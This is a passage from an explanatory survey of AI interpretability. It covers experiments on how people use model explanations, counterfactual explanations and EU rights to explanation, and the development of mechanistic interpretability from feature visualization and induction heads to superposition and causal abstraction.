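Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.5. People gave similar weight to predictions from the clear two-input model, the eight-input black box and a "human expert" whose predictions were the same as the black box's. This time people who saw the model's internal weights were no worse at correcting mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment for themselves.

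Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination was unusual. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but the difference was no longer statistically significant with it. This fits information overload but does not prove it, since a warning might also help people who had noticed the extra bathrooms but trusted the model too much.

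The researchers had designed these apartments by reading the model themselves. They saw the large weight on bathrooms and realised that the model would overprice an apartment with too many. The same weights therefore helped experts looking for a fault but hindered lay people trying to set a price. The two-input model was highly interpretable when measured by forward simulation but less interpretable than a black box when measured by error detection, and neither measure alone defines its interpretability.

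The experiments covered one kind of model, one subject area and participants without special training, so doctors who use a risk score every day might behave differently. But the experiments are good evidence against treating one kind of understanding as proof of another. In later experiments by Ai and colleagues (2025), explanations of circuit problems did not help people more than learning alone, even when language models rated the explanations highly, which is another reason to test people directly.

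### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a model's decision by stating what would have changed it. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got it with £45,000. Such an explanation can help the many people who are affected by a model but will never see its weights and don't want to predict its outputs in general. Wachter and her colleagues distinguished this from explaining a model's internal logic, because it describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model.

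They wanted the explanation to help a person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a better result next time. For example, if the lender has her income wrong, she learns from the letter that the error affected the decision.

To find a counterfactual, a computer keeps the trained model f fixed and searches for a new input x′ that is close to the original x but produces the desired output y′. It looks for the x′ that minimises

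λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises distance from the desired output, y′, and the second penalises distance from the person's real figures. The computer repeats the search with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. The mathematics resembles training, except that the computer adjusts the input instead of the weights.

The result depends on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it normally varies:

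d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

An input's MAD is the typical distance between a person's value and the middle value. Suppose it is 10 for income, 0.1 for debt share and 1 for late payments. The refused applicant needs an income just over 45, a debt share just under 0.4 or one fewer late payment. Dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of about 0.5, 1 and 1, so the letter would mention income, the smallest. If the lender added up the raw changes instead, the distances would be about 5, 0.1 and 1, and the letter would mention debt, which would also be true.

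Another measure of distance gave a nonsensical answer in one of the researchers' tests. They trained a network to predict law students' first-year marks from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average predicted mark. When they measured distance by the sum of squared changes, unadjusted for scale, the answer for one student included an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the MAD measure, the answers changed the exam score and left the grades alone. One white student who scored 39 on the exam would have had an average prediction with a score of 34, while a Black student who scored 28 would have needed both a score of 33.5 and to be white.

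The second answer is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. The first answer came from the same network, so it is not evidence that race had no effect. Wachter and colleagues recognised this limit and recommended statistical tests over many cases to find systematic bias. The regulator has the same problem after reading thousands of true refusal letters without learning whether a lender's network uses postal code.

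The definition also assumes that everything else stays constant. If an applicant changes jobs to earn more, other facts in her file may change too. Wachter and colleagues accepted this assumption because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and because the assumption does no harm when the purpose is to find errors in the data. They suggested giving people several counterfactuals, so that at least one might involve something they can change.

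The counterfactual method fails for photographs. The smallest change that makes a network misclassify a photograph of a dog is often a pattern of alterations that people can barely see. Researchers had already studied such patterns as "adversarial perturbations", a way to make classifiers err. The altered picture satisfies the formula but doesn't help a person understand the classification. Wachter and colleagues attributed the problem to altered pictures lying slightly outside the range of real ones. A useful counterfactual has to describe a case that could exist and is close to the original.

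### The dispute over a right to explanation

Wachter and colleagues also took part in a legal argument about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that the GDPR would require explanations of algorithmic decisions that significantly affect people. Wachter and colleagues replied that it created no legally binding right to such explanations.

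Wachter and colleagues based their argument on the text of the GDPR, which mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory passages that are not binding by themselves. The binding Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues took this to mean a general overview of how the system works, not the reasons for one person's result. They recommended that organisations provide counterfactual explanations even where the law did not require them. Other lawyers read the same articles as creating a right to an explanation, and the wording allowed both readings.

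The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, decided the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached its result, it told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The information it sent even suggested that her credit was very good.

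The Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The judges reasoned that people cannot properly use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. The organisation must explain concisely and clearly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

The judgment therefore sets two conditions that researchers often treated separately. The word "actually" rules out a convincing account of some other procedure, such as the equal weighting that did not match the customer's real assessment. The explanation must also be intelligible, so a complete technical record is not sufficient. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, along with the customer's data and the values it had assigned to them. But the Court of Justice held that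 neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. An account that Erasmus and colleagues would call an explanation may therefore not satisfy the duty to explain under the GDPR.

The judges added that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This resembles the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, although the court rejected their view that no binding right existed. A lender may therefore be able to meet its duty by describing how its decision depends on the applicant's data, without tracing the computation inside its network.

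Companies cannot avoid the duty simply by claiming a trade secret. They must show the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge may therefore see the formula while the customer gets a short explanation in plain language.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. An earlier judgment, from 2023, widened this category. The court ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rules just by having an employee sign off on decisions that follow the score.

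### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a separate right to explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand an explanation from the organisation that used the system, such as a lender, even if it bought the software from another company.

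Article 86 can apply to decisions that are only partly automated, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc concludes that the article matters only when the GDPR gives the person no right to an explanation. One likely example is a loan decision in which an officer considers a model's score together with an interview and other documents.

What the organisation has to explain also differs. Article 86 covers the decision's main elements and "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The loan officer's employer would have to say how she used the score, which nobody could learn by examining the model. These are the resulting demands on a lender, next to the proposal by Wachter and colleagues:

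| | Who receives the explanation | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Anyone who receives an automated decision, favourable or not | Changes to her data that would have altered the result |
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | A person significantly affected by a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and the result |
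| AI Act, Article 86 | A person who considers herself harmed by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The date from which people can use Article 86 has become less clear. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late (recitals, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so formally the right already applies. But Article 86 covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the rules that classify Annex III systems that way do not apply until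 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then, and the amended timetable does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

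## The origin of mechanistic interpretability, 2015 to 2022

A few researchers at Google were trying to find out what the units inside image networks respond to, while psychologists and lawyers were asking what an explanation should do for the person who receives it. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) admitted that they understood "surprisingly little" of why some networks worked and others didn't. Chris Olah was then an intern. The three repeatedly changed a picture's pixels to strengthen a layer's response, which produced the dreamlike images that became known as DeepDream.

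In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert applied this idea to single units, usually called neurons. They started from random noise, calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect a neuron's activation, adjusted the pixels to raise it, and repeated this many times. Saliency maps use similar derivatives to mark influential pixels in an existing photograph, while feature visualization uses them to build a new picture. Whatever appears in that picture is there because it raised the neuron's activation. Searching for the photographs that activate a neuron most is less conclusive, because if they all show dogs on grass, either the dogs or the grass could be responsible.

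Without further constraints, the procedure produced fine-grained noise that activated the neuron strongly but looked like no real photograph, much like the adversarial perturbations that undermine counterfactual explanations of pictures. One remedy was to shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly between adjustments. A single picture could still mislead. In one case, a neuron seemed to detect the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The researchers then generated several pictures that had to differ from each other. Some had no eyes, so the researchers concluded that the neuron mostly detected fur. Real photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur.

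These pictures show what activates a neuron, but not how the network computes the activation or what later layers do with it. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released Lucid, a software library for drawing such pictures, with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. That year Olah also began trying to explain neurons by the weights that connect them.

### A circuit that detects curves

By 2020 Olah was leading this work at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the Circuits series of articles, mostly about an image classifier called InceptionV1, with *Zoom In*. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, such as "curve" or "floppy ear". In older work a feature is an input variable, but here it is a property that the network represents internally, with one neuron or a combination of neurons. The second was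 that weights connect features into circuits, whose algorithms people can work out. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their main example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors earlier in the network. Each neuron has a separate weight for each earlier detector at each position in a five by five grid. For an earlier detector with the same orientation as the neuron, the positive weights form a curve on the grid, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative.

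Suppose, to simplify, that five of the 25 positions lie on this curve and have a weight of 1, while the other 20 have a weight of −0.25. If a photograph contains the right curve, the earlier detector is active at only those five positions and the total is 5. If it contains a texture with small curves everywhere, the detector is active at all 25 positions and the total is 5 − 5 = 0. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, so a line that bends the other way lowers the total.

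Olah and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The neurons responded to artificial drawings of curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, its activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also set all the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original neurons. This is a demanding test, because someone who had misread the weights would probably have built something that didn't detect curves. The account was still incomplete, since many smaller weights remained unexplained and the neurons might occasionally respond to something other than curves.

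A deeper circuit recognises dogs' heads. It detects left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate paths that suppress each other, then combines the paths in neurons that respond to both directions. The network could instead have detected any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, regardless of direction. Its outputs alone might not have shown which of these algorithms it used.

The team had only anecdotal evidence for the claim that similar circuits form across neural networks. They had found curve detectors in several other image networks but had not compared the circuits systematically. If the claim is false, researchers will have to study each important network from scratch.

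Olah and colleagues also proposed a different standard of success. They wanted to study a network as biologists study an organism and to judge claims about it by whether they are true, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted experiments with people and other researchers wanted benchmarks. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. An explanation could meet this standard even if only a few specialists can follow it. The standard is easiest to apply to small parts of a network, and a true account of how a network detects curves reveals little about why it misclassified a particular photograph.

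### Why "mechanistic"

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term's first public use to the Circuits articles. A note in the first of these articles describes his 2018 work as an attempt to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

In social media posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah explained that he had wanted the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which dominated interpretability research on images. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain distrusted the maps, some of which hardly changed even when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah hoped a new name would persuade such sceptics to give the subject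 a second look. People now use the name in several wider senses.

### Reverse engineering a program

Some of the team moved to the AI company Anthropic and began studying language models. There, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They defined it as the attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers, as a programmer might try to turn "complicated binaries into human-readable source code".

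A binary is a program that a compiler has translated into machine instructions. It does the same things as the original but usually lacks the names and comments that helped people read it. A programmer who has only the binary can run it and inspect every instruction, but must work out what each part is for. Someone with a trained network's parameters is in a similar position, except that training never starts from a readable program, so there is no original to check an interpretation against.

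Elhage and colleagues began with very small transformers that had one or two layers of attention heads and lacked the layers of ordinary neurons found in full models. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers. They showed that a head separately determines which earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to draw on and how each of those tokens changes the prediction. For a one-layer model, they could multiply the weights together and read both effects from tables.

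The tables explain a strange kind of error. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep ... in" and "bay" more likely after "keep ... at". The current word, "in" or "at", affects only how strongly the head draws on "keep". The head's contribution to the prediction depends on "keep" alone, so it must also make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict this error before seeing it.

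But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the algorithm was no longer a mystery, but nobody could hold the whole model in their head. By Lipton's standards, the one-layer model has meaningful parts but is far from simulatable.

### Induction heads

In a two-layer model, an attention head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues found that pairs of heads combine in this way to continue repeated patterns. Suppose a model has read ABABA, where A and B stand for any two tokens, and must predict the next token.

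| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A |
| Copied in by the first head | – | A | B | A | B |

The first head, in the first layer, is a "previous-token head". It copies information about the previous token into each position, as the bottom row shows. The second head, in the second layer, is the "induction head". At position 5 the current token is A, so this head attends to the earlier positions with an A in the bottom row. These are positions 2 and 4, which both contain B, and the head copies B into the prediction.

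Without the first head, the second could find earlier copies of A but could not identify the tokens that followed them. A one-layer model can also copy B, but it has to rely on patterns from training about which tokens tend to follow A. The two-layer algorithm works for any A and B. To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where patterns from ordinary language are useless. The induction heads still drew on the right positions. Their weights also had the mathematical properties that matching and copying require.

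*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, defined as better prediction later in a text. The researchers measured in-context learning by comparing a model's average error on the 500th token with that on the 50th. Two of their experiments were causal interventions.

In one experiment, the researchers removed individual attention heads from trained models and ran the models without them. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. The result was less clear for small models that also had multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, because in-context learning could depend on interactions between those layers and the heads.

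The other experiment changed the design of the models before training. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each position it can draw on. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, which normally requires an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues supplied this information directly by mixing each key with the one before it:

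new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

Training sets a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With the redesign, one-layer models, which had developed hardly any in-context learning, developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Removing heads shows what a finished model depends on. The redesigned models add evidence that one-layer models had specifically lacked the ability to match on preceding tokens.

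Olsson and colleagues did no such removals on their largest models. Their main evidence there was timing. Induction heads and most in-context learning appeared together, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting "Potter" during this period of training, as one would expect if they had started to copy. But the induction heads and the in-context learning could have a common cause, such as the model learning more generally to combine its layers. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* later noted that researchers still knew relatively little about why models form several induction heads and how these depend on each other.

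The term "induction head" is central to mechanistic interpretability, yet it describes what a component does without specifying how. Olsson and colleagues defined it by behaviour because they could not yet read the mechanism from the weights of large models. Any head counts if, on repeated random tokens, it draws on the token that followed the last match and makes that token more likely. At least two mechanisms meet this definition. In GPT-2, the researchers saw evidence that an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes their positions to the induction head, which then moves one place forward. For ABABA, the earlier head would locate A at positions 1 and 3, and the induction head would draw on positions 2 and 4. This algorithm differs from the other mechanism but produces the same result, just as the decision tree matches all the symmetry network's answers.

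### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

One neuron in the 2017 pictures responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues examined it again in 2020 and found that it detected whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, rather than a property they share. They called such neurons "polysemantic". These neurons make circuits hard to trace because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

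People had noticed the problem before. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study in which single neurons in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Craven had run into a similar difficulty when he tried to extract rules from individual hidden units.

Two successive layers of InceptionV1 gave a clue to the cause. The first has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The second has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had therefore separated cars from other things before mixing them again. Olah and colleagues called this "superposition" and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

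A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a network has to store how strongly a picture suggests a car and how strongly it suggests a dog, but has room for only one number, h:

h = car − dog

car recovered = h (or zero, if that is negative)

dog recovered = −h (or zero, if that is negative)

A car of strength 0.8 and no dog gives h = 0.8, from which the network correctly recovers 0.8 for the car and 0 for the dog. A dog of strength 0.5 and no car gives h = −0.5, which the network also recovers correctly. If both are present, h is 0.3, and the network recovers 0.3 for the car and 0 for the dog. But if each appears independently in 5 per cent of pictures, they appear together in only one picture in 400, so the network stores two features in a single number with few errors.

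In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover them. With five features and two numbers, a network stored only the two most important features if all five were usually present. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, with some interference. In similar experiments with twenty features, superposition began with opposite pairs, like the car and dog above. It never occurred in networks without the step that turns negative results into zero, because that step removes much of the interference.

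Larger layers have much more room for this. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can give each feature one of these directions, and a neuron then responds to every feature whose direction partly coincides with its own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that features cannot each have their own neuron if they outnumber the neurons.

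Polysemantic neurons can also have causes other than superposition. A network with two neurons could store the sum of "car" and "dog" in one and the difference in the other. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition a widely accepted explanation but cites work in which polysemantic neurons also arose from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results applied to real networks.

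The work of Elhage and colleagues led researchers to try to understand directions instead of single neurons, but directions have no labels, and a layer has infinitely many of them. It also became harder to define a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and chose one that says a feature is, roughly, a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. Researchers cannot apply this definition just by examining the network they have. Later research found that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

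### The parallel history in language research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been looking inside networks since at least 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe took part in the history they describe. Wiegreffe, for example, co-wrote the reply to *Attention is not Explanation*.

The probing classifier was one of their main tools. To find out whether a translation network represents parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through it, records the hidden state for each word, and trains a small separate classifier to predict "noun" or "verb" from those states. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the states contain information about parts of speech. Many early probing studies found that lower layers represented more local properties of a text.

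A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information, or if the classifier has learned the task by itself. Without proper experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded by adding control tasks and restricting the probes. Some also changed the information inside the network to see whether its output changed. Mechanistic interpretability later emphasised this kind of causal evidence.

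From 2017, other researchers linked individual neurons in language networks to sentiment, grammar or particular sequences of words, and many checked their findings by intervening on the neurons. Studies from 2019 linked attention heads to grammatical structure, using both correlations and causal tests.

The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, gave this research a meeting place and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the main ACL conference added a track for interpretability and analysis. By the time Elhage and colleagues published their definition in 2021, language researchers already had their own methods, venues and arguments about what counts as evidence.

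### The charge of repetition

Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability did not know this work. They often came from outside NLP, drawn by concern that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. Popular guides to the field covered language research only from 2021 or 2022 onward. Many NLP researchers were also unaware of the newcomers' work because they did not follow the forums.

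In 2023 several NLP researchers complained publicly that new papers were overlooking earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which researchers replace a value inside a network and observe the effect. A well-known guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but others had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

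Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had already partly replied in 2021. They cited earlier studies of attention heads and did not claim that all their observations about transformers were new. They said their work differed mainly in its goal, which was an "end-to-end mechanistic account" rather than a description of where heads direct their attention. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept some of this. They regard the circuits approach as new and important in computer vision, where saliency maps had dominated, and they credit the work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of heads interact, whereas earlier studies had described heads one at a time. In language research, however, they see the new field's goals and methods as a direct continuation of earlier work.

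The charge seems fair for probing, neuron analysis and patching, all of which NLP researchers had used first. It is weaker for the analysis of the two-layer transformer, where Elhage and colleagues derived an algorithm from the weights and then confirmed it on random sequences. But for larger models, Olsson and colleagues had to rely on interventions and correlations, much as the NLP researchers had. The goal of deriving an algorithm from the weights was not entirely new either, since Rumelhart and colleagues had done this for their tiny symmetry network in 1986, though the Circuits articles attempted it for networks with millions of parameters.

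## Narrower and wider definitions of mechanistic interpretability since 2023

When Elhage and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability in 2021, they meant reverse engineering a transformer's computations. Within a few years, researchers were using the name for almost any attempt to understand a neural network. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four uses:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some of the network's internal values into others, and finding one requires causal methods, such as changing a value and observing the effect.
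- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights and activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the community that grew out of the Circuits articles and the AI safety forums.
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research, especially on language models.

Three studies of attention heads show how the uses differ. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found a correlation between attention and grammatical structure, and Voita and colleagues found a causal relationship. Both papers came from the older language-research community, while the work on induction heads by Olsson and colleagues came from the newer one.

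| | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voita and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Olsson and colleagues | Yes, for small models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads only from their smaller models and relied mainly on evidence from timing for the largest, so only part of their paper fits the narrow technical definition. A study that scores a language model's answers without examining its internals would fit only the broad cultural definition.

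Under the narrow cultural definition, Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by how its lead authors entered the field rather than by its evidence, so two groups could run the same experiment and only one would be doing mechanistic interpretability. They think the technical meaning widened because the usual definitions did not specify acceptable methods. A 2024 workshop, for example, defined the field as reverse engineering a network's algorithms, "often by examining the weights and activations", and many researchers came to count any such examination as mechanistic interpretability. The field's funding and social setting then gave language researchers reasons to adopt the label.

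### A complete path from input to output

Other researchers wanted a narrower definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite several papers from 2021 to 2024 that require an explanation to trace the complete causal path from the model's input, through its internal representations, to its output. Induction heads alone don't meet this requirement because they are only one part of the path. A complete explanation of how a model continues ABABA would also cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting B. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition excludes most early work in the field and that few researchers have adopted it.

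A complete path through every weight would be too long for anyone to follow, so supporters of the strict definition need a shorter description that is still accurate. They usually use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes the version developed by Geiger and colleagues. A researcher proposes a simple model of the network's algorithm, copies an internal value from one run of the network into another (an interchange intervention), and checks whether the simple model predicts the result.

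Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher believes that it adds x and y first and then adds z. She runs it on (1, 2, 3) and on (5, 7, 4), for which the partial sums x + y are 3 and 12. If she replaces the 3 in the first run with the 12 from the second, her hypothesis predicts an output of 12 + 3 = 15. This is a good test because 15 differs from the correct answers for both inputs, which are 6 and 16.

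One network might have two hidden units with the values x + y and z, which the output unit adds together. Copying the first unit's value of 12 into the first run gives 15, as predicted. Another network might have hidden units with the values x and y + z. Copying its first unit gives 5 + 5 = 10, copying its second gives 1 + 11 = 12, and copying both gives 16. The hypothesis fails for this network, even though the two networks produce the same output for every input. A fidelity score compares only outputs, so it would be the same for both networks.

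Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs. They must also decide where in the network to look for the value, and this choice can make the test too easy. For example, a third network has two hidden units, u = x + y + z and v = x + y − z, and outputs u. Neither unit contains x + y, but their average does. If the researcher replaces only that average and keeps half the difference between the units, which is z, then u becomes 12 + 3 = 15 and the hypothesis passes. Yet this network computes the total in one step and never uses v. A successful swap therefore proves less when researchers have more freedom to choose where a value is stored. Seet and colleagues mention recent work in which some claims that a network matched an algorithm became vacuous once researchers no longer assumed that the representations were linear.

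### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) tried to define the field by the kind of explanation its researchers seek. They treat a network's internal computation as an existing explanation of its outputs, which researchers can extract. They count an explanation as part of mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

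"Model-level" restricts the explanation to the neural network. A language model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. A chatbot also includes software that picks one of those tokens and may run other programs or several models together. Anyone who explains a chatbot's answer by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is explaining the larger system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the model-level condition reflects how the field happened to develop. Its drawback is that systems, not models, act in the world, and a group of interacting models may behave in ways that can't be found by analyzing a single model.

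An "ontic" explanation refers only to things that exist in the network. This excludes idealisations that help people predict a network's behaviour but may not correspond to anything inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a 2023 study by Varma and colleagues does not meet this standard, because it explains networks by the "efficiency" of their circuits, a hypothesised quantity.

A "causal-mechanistic" explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps, so this condition is almost as strict as the demand for a complete path. It rules out explanations by correlation (such as explaining ice cream sales by the temperature), by general law, and by purpose (such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood). Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do, so calling a head in a large model an induction head is closer to stating the heart's purpose than to explaining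 how it pumps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not discuss falsifiability separately. In its usual sense, the condition requires that some experiment could contradict the explanation, which rules out claims such as "this unit responds to something important about the applicant". The hypothesis that a network first adds x and y meets the condition, because an output other than 15 would have counted against it.

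They also give three criteria, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for when a network's activations represent something. If a translation network represents whether a word is a noun, a probe should be able to read this from the activations. Removing the information should make the translations worse. Copying the activations for a noun into the run for a verb should make the network more likely to treat the verb as a noun. Many early probing studies checked only the first criterion.

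### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps match too. Let E be an explanation that can be run like a program. For each input, it gives a value sᵢ for layer i, where the network has activations xᵢ. Then E is explanatorily faithful over a set of data D to the extent that

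sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer i, for inputs from D.

The explanation "Add x and y, then add z" is behaviourally faithful to all three of the adding networks but explanatorily faithful only to the first. The decision tree that agreed with the symmetry network on all 64 rows was also only behaviourally faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had found the older idea of faithfulness hard to measure, and the definition turns it into a comparison that a computer can make.

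The comparison still depends on human choices, because the definition doesn't specify how close a match has to be or how to measure closeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that both depend on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to guarantee that a network is safe needs a much closer match than someone who wants to steer it roughly in one direction. The comparison can also fail when a useful explanation describes the work of five layers as a single step, because nothing in the explanation corresponds to the four layers in between. Causal abstraction handles this case better because it tests only the values that appear in the simple model.

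The definition also assumes that there is one true account for explanations to match. A footnote in the paper refers to an argument that this account is unique, but the cross-reference is broken.

### Whether people can understand what networks learn

An explanation could meet all four conditions and still be beyond anyone's understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but which nobody could ever translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field cannot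 succeed without the principle, but they offer no argument that it is true.

The successes so far are weak evidence that people can understand the concepts networks use. Researchers have fully explained the symmetry network and rebuilt curve detectors by hand, but these are small tasks that people already understood. As Barez and colleagues point out, most interpretability research looks for concepts that people can readily understand, and few researchers study the others. Such a search would find many understandable features even if alien ones were common. They also cite a 2025 argument by Hewitt and colleagues that networks may represent things for which people have no words. People can learn new words, though, so a missing word is a smaller obstacle than an alien concept.

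The amount there is to understand in a model may be a bigger problem than how alien it is. The one-layer transformer that Elhage and colleagues analysed contained nothing alien, but its tables were too large for anyone to hold in mind. The strong principle could be true of such a model, because a person with unlimited time could understand any entry in the tables, but the model as a whole would still be too large to understand.

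Nobody can yet test the principle, because it applies only to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. If researchers fail for ten years to understand a feature, they cannot tell whether the feature is alien or they need more time. The conjecture therefore does not yet meet the standard of falsifiability that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for explanations.

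### Several circuits for one behaviour

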